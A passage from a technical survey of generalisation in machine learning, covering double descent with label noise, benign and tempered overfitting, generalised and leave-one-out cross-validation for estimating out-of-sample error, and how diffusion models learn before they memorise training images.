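In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. All three eventually fitted the wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest had a second descent, which began at around epoch 7,000. Inside the networks, the average responses to correctly labelled and mislabelled images of, for example, frogs grew apart in the deeper layers. New images that the network classified correctly produced responses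 close to those of the correctly labelled training images. The network seems to handle mislabelled images separately, so they interfere less with the rest. This separation isn't enough for a second descent, because it was about as strong in the network with four hidden layers, which had none, as in the largest.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, reach a less favourable view. They compared each network's accuracy with that of a new linear classifier fitted to its last hidden layer. The new classifier did better on the correct labels, so the hidden layer held information that the network's final layer was not using well. The hidden layer also got worse as test accuracy fell. During the recovery, the wrong labels influenced the updates to the final layer more than the correct ones did. When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise, the double descent and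 all these symptoms disappeared, and they attribute both to an unusual way of training.

### Benign overfitting

In double descent, networks recover from memorising noise but may still perform worse than if they had never fitted the noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when a model can fit noisy targets exactly and still have nearly the lowest possible error on new data. They studied linear regression with more parameters than examples, using the exact fit with the smallest parameter norm, which is also the solution that gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

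Suppose a training set has 100 examples. The inputs have five directions with variance 1, which determine the true regression function, and 10,000 directions with variance 0.001, which have no effect on it. The low-variance part of each input has a squared length of about 10, and because there are so many directions, the low-variance parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. They therefore add about 10 to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix K and almost nothing elsewhere, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty of strength 10. The five signal modes have eigenvalues of about 100, so the model fits about 100/110, or 91%, of the signal's amplitude through the five high-variance directions.

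The model uses the low-variance directions to fit what is left of the targets, which is mostly noise. These directions have little effect on the prediction at a new input, because the new input's low-variance part is nearly perpendicular to those of all 100 training inputs. They add about σ² × 100/10,000, or 0.01σ², to the out-of-sample error. The noise fitted in the five signal directions adds about 0.04σ². The model's training error is zero. Its out-of-sample error is about 1.05σ² plus just under 1% of the signal's variance, compared with a best possible error of σ².

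Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version. Sort the variances of the input directions from largest to smallest. Let k* be the smallest number of leading directions to set aside so that the total variance of the rest is at least a constant times n times the largest variance among them. Let R be the square of that total divided by the sum of the squared variances, which measures how many directions effectively share the noise. Up to constant factors, the noise raises the out-of-sample error by

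σ²(k*/n + n/R).

In the example, k* is 5 and R is 10,000, which gives 0.06σ². Overfitting is benign only if there are few important directions and many unimportant ones compared with n. The total variance must also be small compared with n, because otherwise the implicit ridge penalty suppresses the signal.

These conditions are hard to satisfy if the list of variances is fixed and infinitely long. Among variances that fall as 1/(kᵅ ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, so that the variances decay barely fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are much easier to satisfy when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than n. The leading variances can then fall exponentially, as long as every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance, neither too large in total nor exponentially small.

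### Tempered overfitting

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue that overfitting in neural networks trained on real data usually falls between benign and catastrophic. They classify learning procedures by their out-of-sample error as the number of examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it settles at a finite value above that, and catastrophic if it grows without bound (or, for a classifier, becomes as bad as guessing). The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, is a simple tempered procedure. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) notes that the rule's error with unlimited data is at most twice the lowest possible.

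For kernel regression without a penalty, the outcome depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximate formula for the out-of-sample error. Each mode has a learnability Lᵢ between 0 and 1, the share of it that the model learns from n examples, and the learnabilities add up to n. The error is then

n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × (unlearned signal + σ²).

If the eigenvalue of mode i falls as 1/iᵅ, with α above 1, the sum of the squared learnabilities is n(1 − 1/α). The factor that multiplies the noise variance σ² is then α, so the error is ασ² when the model has learned all the signal. Eigenvalues that decay faster than any power of 1/i give catastrophic overfitting, and Mallinar and colleagues put the Gaussian kernel in this class.

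So the eigenvalue decay that makes early stopping work well makes interpolation worse. A kernel with a strong spectral bias has few rapidly varying modes that could absorb the noise with small coefficients. It can fit noise only by combining smooth functions with very large coefficients, which spreads the errors across wide regions. According to *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025), Medvedev and colleagues have since shown that in any fixed dimension the interpolating Gaussian kernel never reaches the lowest possible error, however one tunes its width, and that with enough noise it is often worse than a model that ignores the inputs.

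The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network belongs to the tempered class. For inputs that vary in d independent ways, its eigenvalues fall as 1/i^((d+1)/d), so the error is σ²(1 + 1/d). Memorised noise therefore does less harm when d is larger. The error is 2σ² on a circle, where d is 1, and 1.1σ² when d is 10.

Experiments on real networks mostly agreed. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 with some labels flipped. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as they added training images. On a two-digit version of SVHN, networks whose training was stopped at the best time approached zero test error despite the noise, but networks trained to interpolation did not. In a regression task with a constant target and noise of variance 1, the test error was close to optimal until the training error fell below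 1, then rose for the rest of training. If the noise variance were known, stopping by Morozov's discrepancy principle would have ended training at about the right time.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extends the negative results on smooth interpolation to functions whose derivatives have a limited total size. For a range of smoothness levels, it proves that any interpolating function nearly as smooth as the smoothest possible one has an excess error above some positive constant, however many training examples there are. A smooth function that fits a noisy label must also be wrong in a surrounding region with a volume of about 1/n, where n is the number of examples. A constant fraction of the points have such a region, so together the regions cover a constant share of the input space. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives an error bound for neural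 networks that fit corrupted labels. This bound also levels off, at a value proportional to the share of corrupted labels.

### Storing noise in spikes

Memorised noise would do little harm if the function returned to its correct value very close to each noisy point, because the regions where it was wrong would be negligible. Such a function has steep spikes, and therefore strong high-frequency components. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, showed that kernels and neural networks can produce such functions, even with inputs of one or two dimensions.

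"Mind the Spikes" (2023) proves that ordinary kernels within a certain range of smoothness cannot fit noise harmlessly when the input dimension is fixed. The result covers every function whose training error is below the noise variance σ² by a fixed fraction and whose overall steepness is comparable to that of the kernel's own interpolating solution. All such functions have an excess error of at least a constant times σ², whether they interpolate the training data or merely overfit it.

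Their remedy is to add a second, very narrow kernel of small height ρ to an ordinary smooth kernel. The narrow kernel equals ρ when two inputs coincide and almost 0 for any two different training inputs. On the training set it therefore adds ρ to the diagonal of the smooth Gram matrix K, just as a ridge penalty would, and the coefficients are (K + ρI)⁻¹y. Away from the training points the narrow kernel contributes almost nothing, so the prediction is nearly that of ridge regression with penalty ρ. At the training points it adds spikes of height ρ(K + ρI)⁻¹y = y − K(K + ρI)⁻¹y, which are the training residuals of the ridge regression. The combined model therefore has zero training error, but elsewhere it predicts almost the same values as the well-regularised smooth model.

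Haas and colleagues proved that such a model approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, if the spikes narrow fast enough and ρ shrinks slowly enough. The spikes must be slightly narrower than n^(−2/d), which is about the distance between the closest two of n random points in d dimensions. Interpolation therefore allows much wider spikes in high dimensions. For 1,000 examples, n^(−2/d) is a millionth of the width of the input space in one dimension but a quarter of it in ten.

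To get the same effect in a neural network, Haas and colleagues added a small, fast sine wave to the ReLU activation function. The wave had an amplitude of about 0.014 and a period of about 0.06. They trained a network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 points on a circle, with noise of variance 0.25. An ordinary ReLU network fitted the points too smoothly, and its test error rose during training. With the sine wave added, the network quickly interpolated the data and its test error stayed near the optimum. Removing the sine wave from the trained network left a smooth curve close to the true function. Other amplitudes and frequencies did worse, and they say it remains unclear how to design such activation functions for larger networks and harder data.

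The damage from high-frequency components therefore depends on how much of the input space they affect. It is worst at intermediate frequencies, where the wiggles are wide enough to reach new inputs.

### Whether small datasets qualify

Benign and tempered overfitting describe behaviour with unlimited data, but Bartlett and colleagues' formula also applies to a fixed number of examples. Natural photographs offer a rough test. The amplitude of their patterns falls roughly as one over spatial frequency, so the variance falls as one over frequency squared. The number of patterns up to a given frequency grows as the square of that frequency, so the variance of the i-th largest direction is roughly proportional to 1/i. The table applies the formula to greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 1,024 directions, with the unknown constant in the definition of k* set to 1. The last column gives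 the size of the term that bounds how much signal the model misses, relative to the signal's strength.

| Examples | k* | R | Noise term, k*/n + n/R | Signal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 114 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 27 | 370 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | none | none | of order 1 | 0.09 |

No row meets both conditions. With 20 examples there are enough spare directions to absorb much of the noise but too few data to learn the signal, while 1,000 examples are enough to learn the signal but leave too few spare directions to absorb the noise. Using images of 224 by 224 pixels would reduce the noise term for 100 examples from 0.54 to about 0.23, which is still not close to zero. These figures are for linear regression on pixels, and the constants are uncertain, so only the general pattern is reliable.

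Results for neural networks are similar. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof that two-layer networks learning a constant function from partly flipped labels overfit benignly when the number of input dimensions is at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of training examples. For 100 examples, n² log n is about 46,000, but a CIFAR photograph has only 3,072 pixel values. Real images also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Having fewer examples raises the ratio of dimensions to examples, but a dataset still has to be very small or very high-dimensional to meet this condition.

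Small datasets also leave more of the signal unresolved, which adds effective noise even when every label is correct. In the formula of Mallinar and colleagues, the factor that amplifies the noise also multiplies the unlearned signal. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that modes too high for the data to resolve act like label noise and can cause double descent in a linear model with no noise.

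### Telling interpolating models apart

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five methods on 4,096 examples, about 15% of them with flipped labels. All five fit the training labels almost perfectly. On new inputs, their error rates exceed the lowest possible rate by 0.1 percentage points for a specially built method, 0.5 for a random forest, 6.4 for gradient boosting, 12.5 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 13.1 for a full decision tree.

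Nikolaou proves that every interpolating classifier stores the same amount of label noise, but that classifiers differ in how much of it affects their predictions on new inputs. To estimate this effect, one trains the same method on two separate halves of the data and measures how much the predictions disagree on unlabelled inputs. The two halves contain different label errors, so the predictions will disagree if memorised noise affects them. On 15 real datasets with label noise, choosing between methods this way lost 60% less accuracy, relative to the best choice, than using a single held-out set, and did about as well as five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation.

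Like Zhang, Xiong and Wu's spectrum, this criterion needs no labels beyond those used for training, and it has a clearer theoretical basis. It fails when labelling errors favour one class, and when the candidate models underfit, because two models can agree and both be wrong. It also requires splitting the data in half, so each model it compares has seen only half of an already small dataset.

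## 2020 to 2024: estimating out-of-sample error from training residuals

Held-out data and Nikolaou's criterion both take examples away from training, which is a drawback when there are few. Mallows's correction uses every example but needs the noise variance. From 2020, theorists working on kernel regression found conditions under which the training error can be corrected using only the training data, without knowing the noise variance.

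### Error mode by mode

Kernel ridge regression is kernel regression with a penalty of strength δ on complicated functions. When δ is zero it interpolates the training data, and its predictions match those of a very wide network trained to convergence from an initial output of zero. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derived the average out-of-sample error of kernel ridge regression for any number of training examples. The error is a sum with one term for each mode of the kernel, where a mode is a function defined over all possible inputs, not a pattern across one training set. As the dataset grows, the terms for modes with large eigenvalues shrink first.

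Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, wrote the result in terms of learnability, the share of a mode that the model learns, which Mallinar and colleagues later used in their error formula. For a mode with eigenvalue λᵢ it is

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

where the constant κ is the same for all modes and solves

n = ΣLᵢ + δ/κ.

The model learns modes with eigenvalues far above κ almost completely, and modes far below it hardly at all. Adding training examples lowers κ. The unlearned signal in that error formula is Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ², where vᵢ² is the signal strength in mode i.

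The table shows the learnabilities when there is no penalty and the eigenvalues fall as 1/i², which is roughly the decay for a ReLU network with inputs on a circle.

| Examples | Mode 1 | Mode 10 | Mode 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.309 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

Learning a mode ten times higher takes ten times as many examples, though Basri and colleagues' upper bound had allowed for a hundred times as many. Spectral bias therefore applies to dataset size as well as training time, and a network trained on a small dataset doesn't learn the high modes however long it trains.

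With many input coordinates, the modes are learned in stages as the training set grows. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Bordelon and colleagues found that on the order of d^l examples are enough to learn all frequencies below l and part of frequency l, but none above it. With d = 100, frequency 1 takes on the order of a hundred examples, frequency 2 ten thousand and frequency 3 a million.

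Simon and colleagues showed that the error on a mode with a small eigenvalue rises at first as the number of examples n grows from zero, because the model fits the mode's signal with an easier mode. This is the same aliasing as in the eight-point example. With eigenvalues of 1/i² and no penalty, this initial rise occurs for every mode except the first.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, tested the theory on real images. They used the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network to separate handwritten zeros from ones, and eights from nines. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the error fell faster for zeros and ones because more of that task's target function lay in the modes with the largest eigenvalues. The predicted error curves closely matched the measured ones.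 When they added noise to the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error first rose with more examples and then fell, as predicted.

### The ratio of the two errors

These formulas cannot help someone who has only a training set, since they require the signal in every mode and the noise variance. Simon and colleagues, however, also give a formula for the training error, which they take from Canatar and colleagues:

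training error = (δ/(nκ))² × out-of-sample error.

The signal and the noise affect both errors in the same proportion, so neither appears in their ratio. Dividing the equation for κ by n shows that δ/(nκ) equals 1 − ΣLᵢ/n, the fraction of the n examples' capacity that the model has not used. Under a heavy penalty, this fraction is close to 1 and the training error is close to the out-of-sample error. If the learnabilities add up to 90% of n, the fraction is 0.1 and the out-of-sample error is 100 times the training error. At interpolation the fraction is zero, so the training error is zero however large the out-of-sample error is.

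The correction also becomes more sensitive to errors in the learnabilities as their sum approaches n. If the sum is 89% of n but someone uses 90%, the multiplier is 100 instead of about 83.

Unlike Mallows's correction, this one doesn't need the noise variance, because it applies to new inputs drawn at random. At new inputs, signal that the data cannot resolve acts like noise, so there is no need to separate the two. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) makes this equivalence explicit by treating the noise as an extra input coordinate, scaled down until it is tiny, with a very large true coefficient. The coordinate times its coefficient still equals the noise, but the coordinate is too small for ridge regression to use. A noisy problem is therefore the limit of a sequence of noiseless problems with complicated targets.

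The derivation is not rigorous. It replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones, a step that Simon and colleagues support with experiments.

The ratio also suggests how long training error remains a reliable guide to out-of-sample error. Since early stopping resembles a ridge penalty, Simon and colleagues treat n/δ as an effective training time and compare it with 1/κ₀, where κ₀ is the value of κ without a penalty. When the effective time is well below 1/κ₀, training and out-of-sample error are nearly equal, and adding examples would barely change either. Once it is well above 1/κ₀, the model has interpolated the data, and only more examples would help. With eigenvalues of 1/i², 1/κ₀ is about 4,100 for 100 examples and about 406,000 for 1,000, so with ten times the data, training error remains reliable for about a hundred times as long.

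They offer this as an explanation of the "deep bootstrap", the observation that the error curves of networks trained on different amounts of data coincide early in training and separate only when the networks are close to interpolating the smaller datasets. Kernel ridge regression on MNIST reproduced the pattern, and the curves separated at about the predicted times. The comparison with neural networks is an analogy, because those networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

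### Generalised cross-validation

Using the ratio requires κ, which depends on the kernel's eigenvalues over all possible inputs. The training set offers a substitute. The effective degrees of freedom of ridge regression, Σμᵢ/(μᵢ + δ), where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix K, closely approximate the sum of the learnabilities. This gives

estimated out-of-sample error = training error/(1 − df/n)²,

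where df is the effective degrees of freedom. Craven and Wahba had proposed this formula in the 1970s, as a modified form of cross-validation, and called it generalised cross-validation (GCV).

Wei and colleagues tested GCV on kernels from real image networks. They took ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, most of them already trained on ImageNet, computed each network's NTK at its current parameters, and used it for kernel ridge regression on five image datasets. They varied the number of examples and the penalty, and compared the GCV estimates with the error on new images. More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms, and the correlation between the two was between 0.979 and 0.999 on each dataset.

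Two other kinds of estimate did much worse. One, based on the size of the fitted coefficients, correlated negatively with the true error, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.79. It grew with the number of examples while the true error fell. The other used only the eigenvalues of the kernel, and its correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.98. It did not account for how well the target lined up with the modes, which the training error reflects.

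GCV was least accurate for weak penalties, and the bound that Wei and colleagues proved on its error also grows as the penalty shrinks. Their result concerns kernel regression, and GCV does not estimate the error of networks fine-tuned by gradient descent. Those networks had lower error rates than kernel regression, for example 4.3% against 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% against 21.3% on Food-101, a set of food photographs.

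### The hundred points again

Gradient descent on a linear model also has effective degrees of freedom, so GCV can be computed for the hundred-point example. In that example, five fast modes contain all the signal and 95 slow modes contain only noise of variance 1.

| Step | Effective degrees of freedom | Training error | GCV | Error on fresh targets, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
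| 139 | 52.7 | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 1.99 |

GCV stays at 1.05 while the error on fresh targets almost doubles. Once the model has learned the signal, the residual in each slow mode is a fraction r of the original noise. The training error is then 0.95r² on average, and 1 − df/n is 0.95r. GCV divides the training error by the square of 1 − df/n, so r cancels and the result is 1/0.95, or 1.05, at every later step.

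Mallows's correction adds 2σ²df/n to the training error. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) divides the training error by (1 − df/n)², which is nearly the same as adding 2df/n times the training error when df/n is small. The two corrections therefore agree as long as the training error is close to σ², which holds only while the model has used few degrees of freedom. Later, memorisation shrinks the training error, and the GCV correction shrinks relative to Mallows's. For the two to agree, the noise variance would have to be 1.00 at step 10, 0.78 at step 139 and 0.53 at step 1,000, but it is 1 throughout.

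But GCV's guarantees are for new random inputs, and the last column of the table is for the training inputs. At new inputs, 1.05 may be correct. The interpolating model in the benign-overfitting example had an out-of-sample error of about 1.05σ² plus just under 1% of the signal's variance. As the penalty goes to zero in that example, the training error and (1 − df/n)² shrink at the same rate, so GCV approaches a finite limit of about 1.04σ² plus 0.9% of the signal's variance. GCV can therefore use the targets and the Gram matrix to estimate the out-of-sample error of a model whose training residuals are all zero.

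The second hundred-point dataset has half the noise of the first and a signal in the slow modes. Its expected training errors and Gram matrix are the same, so GCV is again 1.05 on average, although the errors on fresh targets at the old inputs are lower. If the slow modes come from thousands of weak input directions, 100 examples are too few to learn a signal spread across them. The signal then adds 0.5 to the error at new inputs, as much as the missing noise would have added, so the total is about 1.05 for both datasets.

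So 1.05 is wrong for someone who will repeat measurements at the same 100 inputs, but about right for someone who will apply the model to new inputs, provided that the slow modes arise in this way. The example does not specify where its inputs come from, and we cannot determine this from the training errors.

### Gradient descent and leave-one-out

The hundred-point example hides a more serious problem because its 95 slow modes share one eigenvalue. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) proved in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that GCV gives the wrong out-of-sample error at essentially every stopping time, even with unlimited data. They proved this for a favourable case, with a truly linear target and independent, normally distributed input coordinates. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 coordinates, the GCV estimate moved far from the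 true error as training went on.

GCV can greatly overestimate the error after long training because the estimate comes to depend on a single mode. Suppose there are 100 modes, all with different eigenvalues. Eventually the slowest mode still has a fraction r of its original residual ε, and the other residuals are negligible in comparison. The training error is then r²ε²/100 and 1 − df/n is r/100, so GCV approaches 100ε². This is about a hundred times too large if ε is typical of the noise. Ridge regression avoids the problem because, for a weak penalty δ, the residual fraction in each mode is close to δ/μᵢ. As δ shrinks, these fractions stay in fixed proportion, so no single mode dominates.

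Early-stopped gradient descent and ridge regression therefore differ in a way that matters here, although Ali and colleagues had shown that they have similar errors.

Patil and colleagues also proved that leave-one-out cross-validation does work for gradient descent. This method trains the model once for each example, with that example left out, and averages the squared errors on the left-out examples. As the numbers of examples and coordinates grow together, the estimate approaches the true error at all stopping times at once, so stopping where the estimate is lowest becomes as good as stopping at the best possible time. The true function does not have to be linear, but the number of steps must grow more slowly than the number of examples.

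The proof covers least squares and assumes independent examples. Consecutive weather maps, for instance, are not independent, so a model trained without one of them can still learn much of it from its neighbours. The result also holds only in the limit of large datasets, so it does not rule out the kind of problem that Efron found with 20 examples.

GCV began as an approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation, and it fails because of that approximation. For ridge regression, the error on a left-out example is exactly its training residual divided by 1 − Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the weight of the example's target in its own prediction. GCV replaces each Hᵢᵢ with the average, df/n. The exact formula holds because, if example i is returned to the training set with its target set to the prediction of the model trained without it, its residual is zero and the fit does not change. The formula then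 follows with a little algebra.

With gradient descent, adding the example back does change the fit. The model's prediction for example i changes during training, so a target fixed at the final prediction leaves residuals at earlier steps, and these change the parameters. Patil and colleagues restore the equivalence by updating the target at each step to match the left-out model's current prediction. This gives an exact shortcut that needs no retraining. If the number of steps is proportional to n, the computation falls from order n⁴ to order n³. They present the shortcut as a proof of concept because it requires a decomposition of the data matrix that takes too much computation for large problems.

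Other approximations avoid the n refits of leave-one-out cross-validation for models defined as the solution of a minimisation problem. *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference* (2025) explains their advantage over the common five-fold method, which estimates the error of models trained on only four fifths of the data, such as 80 of 100 examples.

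### Trained networks in 2025 and 2026

For networks whose kernel changes during training, the degrees of freedom in GCV have no clear meaning, and researchers have tried several replacements. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tested a criterion that Takeuchi proposed in 1976. It adds the trace of H⁻¹C to the training loss, where H is the curvature of the loss and C measures how much gradients vary between examples. The trace acts as an effective number of parameters, like the degrees of freedom in a linear model.

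The experiments covered more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four image datasets. The criterion correlated well with the gap between training and test loss in networks with far more parameters than examples, where the fixed-kernel theory is more likely to apply. Among small networks with fewer parameters than examples, the correlation was also high for linear networks and for those with skip connections. It was absent for a two-layer nonlinear network and negative, even with exact computation, for a three-layer one without skip connections. The exact criterion is impractical for most networks. It would need over 200 terabytes of memory for an eight-layer ResNet, so the experiments used approximations for the larger networks.

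The experiments used validation data to estimate the correction, so they do not show that training data alone would have been enough. They also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, two common techniques that can take a network further from the fixed-kernel regime.

*Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) gives a method for estimating the out-of-sample error of networks that learn features. The method uses only the training data and needs neither the true function nor the noise variance. Training fits the first layer's weights to the training inputs, so the layer's response to those inputs differs systematically from its response to new ones. At each step, the method uses the gradients from all earlier steps to calculate a correction for this difference. It then passes the corrected responses through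 the remaining layers and compares the outputs with the training targets. Han and Imaizumi proved that the estimate approaches the true out-of-sample error at every step as the numbers of examples and input coordinates grow together.

In simulations with 300 examples, 600 coordinates and ten units per layer, the estimates followed the true error closely for networks with two, three and five layers. The true error of the two-layer network began to rise around step 40, and the estimate rose with it, so the estimate could have been used to decide when to stop training. The weights moved well away from their starting values, whereas a fixed-kernel theory assumes they stay close to them.

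The estimate becomes unreliable when the network is wide compared with the dataset. Its error grew as the number of units rose from 10% to 50% of the number of examples. With a few hundred examples, this rules out most commonly used networks. The estimate also fluctuated and drifted with ReLU units, because the correction uses the second derivative of the activation function. The theory assumes that the input coordinates are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. The simulations used only artificial data.

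*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) extends leave-one-out to trained networks by writing each left-out error as the sum of the training residual and the displacement, which is how much the prediction for an example changes when that example is removed from the training set. In a network that interpolates, every training residual is zero, so the estimate consists entirely of displacements. Calculating them requires a good account of how the network would have trained without each example.

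## 2023 to 2026: learning, then memorising, in diffusion models

For diffusion models, unlike most networks, the function that minimises training error has a simple, known formula. A model that matched it would produce only copies of its training images. Some large models do produce a few copies. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work in which Carlini and colleagues obtained near-exact copies of training images from Imagen, which reportedly did not overfit. Most images from such models are new, however, so something must keep training from reaching the exact minimum.

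### The score and its jagged part

To make a training example, one takes a clean image x and mixes it with random noise z, which has an independent, normally distributed value for each pixel:

u = ρx + σz, with ρ² + σ² = 1.

A small σ gives a slightly grainy picture, and a σ near 1 gives almost pure noise. The network receives u and the noise level and predicts z. The training error is the average squared difference between the prediction and z. Training repeats this at many noise levels, with fresh noise each time. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. The score is the best possible prediction divided by −σ, and it points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest.

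Many clean images could have produced the same u, so the best prediction averages over them and gives more weight to the likelier ones. When the training set has n images, those n are the only candidates. The exact minimiser of the training error therefore estimates the clean image as a weighted average of the training images, in which image k has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖u − ρxₖ‖²/(2σ²)).

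This estimate corresponds to the empirical score. The formula holds for whatever the model generates, including the residuals of another model.

Suppose an image is a single pixel and the training set has two images, with brightness 0 and 1. Let σ be 0.1, so that ρ is close enough to 1 to ignore. For a noisy brightness of 0.6, the squared distances to the two images are 0.36 and 0.16, so the brighter image has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the other, and the estimate is almost exactly 1. For a noisy brightness of 0.4, the estimate is almost exactly 0. Between these two points it rises with a maximum slope of 25. If real images have brightnesses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right estimate for 0.6 is about 0.6, and the right function is nearly a straight line instead of the step that the empirical score gives.

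With 100 evenly spaced training images, the gaps would be a tenth of the noise, and the steps would merge into the line. This doesn't work for real images, which have so many pixels that any two are far apart compared with a small amount of noise. For the steps to merge, the dataset would have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The empirical score has a smooth part close to the true score and a jagged part that depends on which images are in the training set. Training draws new noise at every step, so a network can memorise the positions of the training images but not the noise.

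Li, Lin and Yu (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Memory and Overfitting Phenomena in Stochastic Interpolation Models*, proved that generation with the exact minimiser of the training loss ends at a training image. As the noise level falls, the weights the minimiser gives the training images concentrate on the nearest one, and the sample moves towards it. Under their assumptions, generation in finite steps of size h ends within a distance of order √h of a training image. If the network differs from the exact minimiser, the bound on this distance grows with the square root of the average squared difference between them, so a very small training error forces generated images towards the training set. Their models trained on 256, 1,024 and 4,096 ImageNet photographs produced images that closely resembled their nearest training examples.

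"Jagged" refers to function frequency, not to fine detail in the image. Fine detail can also appear late in training, for other reasons. Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching*, trained a close relative of diffusion models on ImageNet. With the standard loss, the generated images had about 20% too much power at low and middle spatial frequencies and up to nearly 60% too little at the highest. With a loss that weights spatial frequencies more evenly, textures such as a tiger's stripes appeared much earlier. The stripes are real detail that the standard model was slow to learn, so texture that appears late is not evidence of memorisation.

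### Two times in training

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long a network takes to reach the jagged part. They trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, which they reduced to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. Their networks were U-Nets, convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions, with about 4 million parameters in the main experiments. The training sets had between 128 and 32,768 images. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a constant step size, because adaptive optimisers would have made training times harder to compare. Most runs lasted at least 2 million steps, and the longest lasted 11 million.

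At 40 points during each run they generated 10,000 images. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented inside another network, and is lower for better samples. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A new face is usually about equally far from its two nearest neighbours, while a copy is much closer to one of them. The scaling they found didn't depend on the choice of one third. (The test would miss a copy of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, since both distances would then be tiny.)

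The FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set, and then stayed flat. Copies appeared only later, after about 300 steps per training image. If that rule holds, it gives the following times for a network of this size.

| Training images | Steps before copies appear | Multiple of the 100,000 steps needed for good samples |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 38,000 | 0.4 |
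| 512 | 154,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 307,000 | 3.1 |
| 4,096 | 1.2 million | 12 |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million | 98 |

A diffusion model trained on fewer than about 330 face images starts copying them before its samples are good, so no stopping time gives good new faces. A model trained on 1,024 images produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but by 1.62 million steps 47.2% of its images were copies.

Bonnaire and colleagues also tracked the training error and the error on 2,048 held-out faces at one low noise level, with σ about 0.14. The two errors were nearly indistinguishable at first, but then the training error kept falling while the test error rose. The training step at which they diverged was again proportional to the number of images, and it consistently came before the model first generated copies of training images. A network has to fit the empirical score quite closely before its samples collapse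 onto training images, so overfitting is visible in the loss curves before it is visible in the samples.

Repetition does not explain the proportionality, although a network trained on fewer images does process each of them more often. With batches of 512 images, each image has gone through the network about 150,000 times when copying starts, whatever the size of the set. Bonnaire and colleagues tested repetition as the cause by using the whole training set at every step, for sets of 128 to 512 images. Each image then goes through once per step, so if repetition were the cause, copying would begin at the same step for every set. It still began later for larger sets, in proportion to their size. They found the same in a smaller problem with eight-dimensional data from two overlapping clusters, using full batches and up to 4,096 examples. Adam, the usual optimiser for diffusion models, greatly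 shortened both times but left the proportionality intact.

Doubling the width of the U-Net roughly halved both the time it took to learn and the time it took to memorise, over a range from 1 million to 16 million parameters. The smallest dataset with a safe stopping time therefore stayed about the same size, although one might expect larger networks to be more prone to memorising.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the irregularity of the empirical score and consider it "likely rooted in the spectral bias of neural networks". Their experiments with faces didn't measure the frequency of the learned function, so the link to spectral bias remained a conjecture. They solved a simplified case, a two-layer network that trains only its second layer on normally distributed data. Its modes form two well-separated groups, one learned quickly and the other slowly. Training and test error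 both fall while the network learns the fast group, but test error rises while it learns the slow group, even as training error continues to fall.

### Why the delay grows with the dataset

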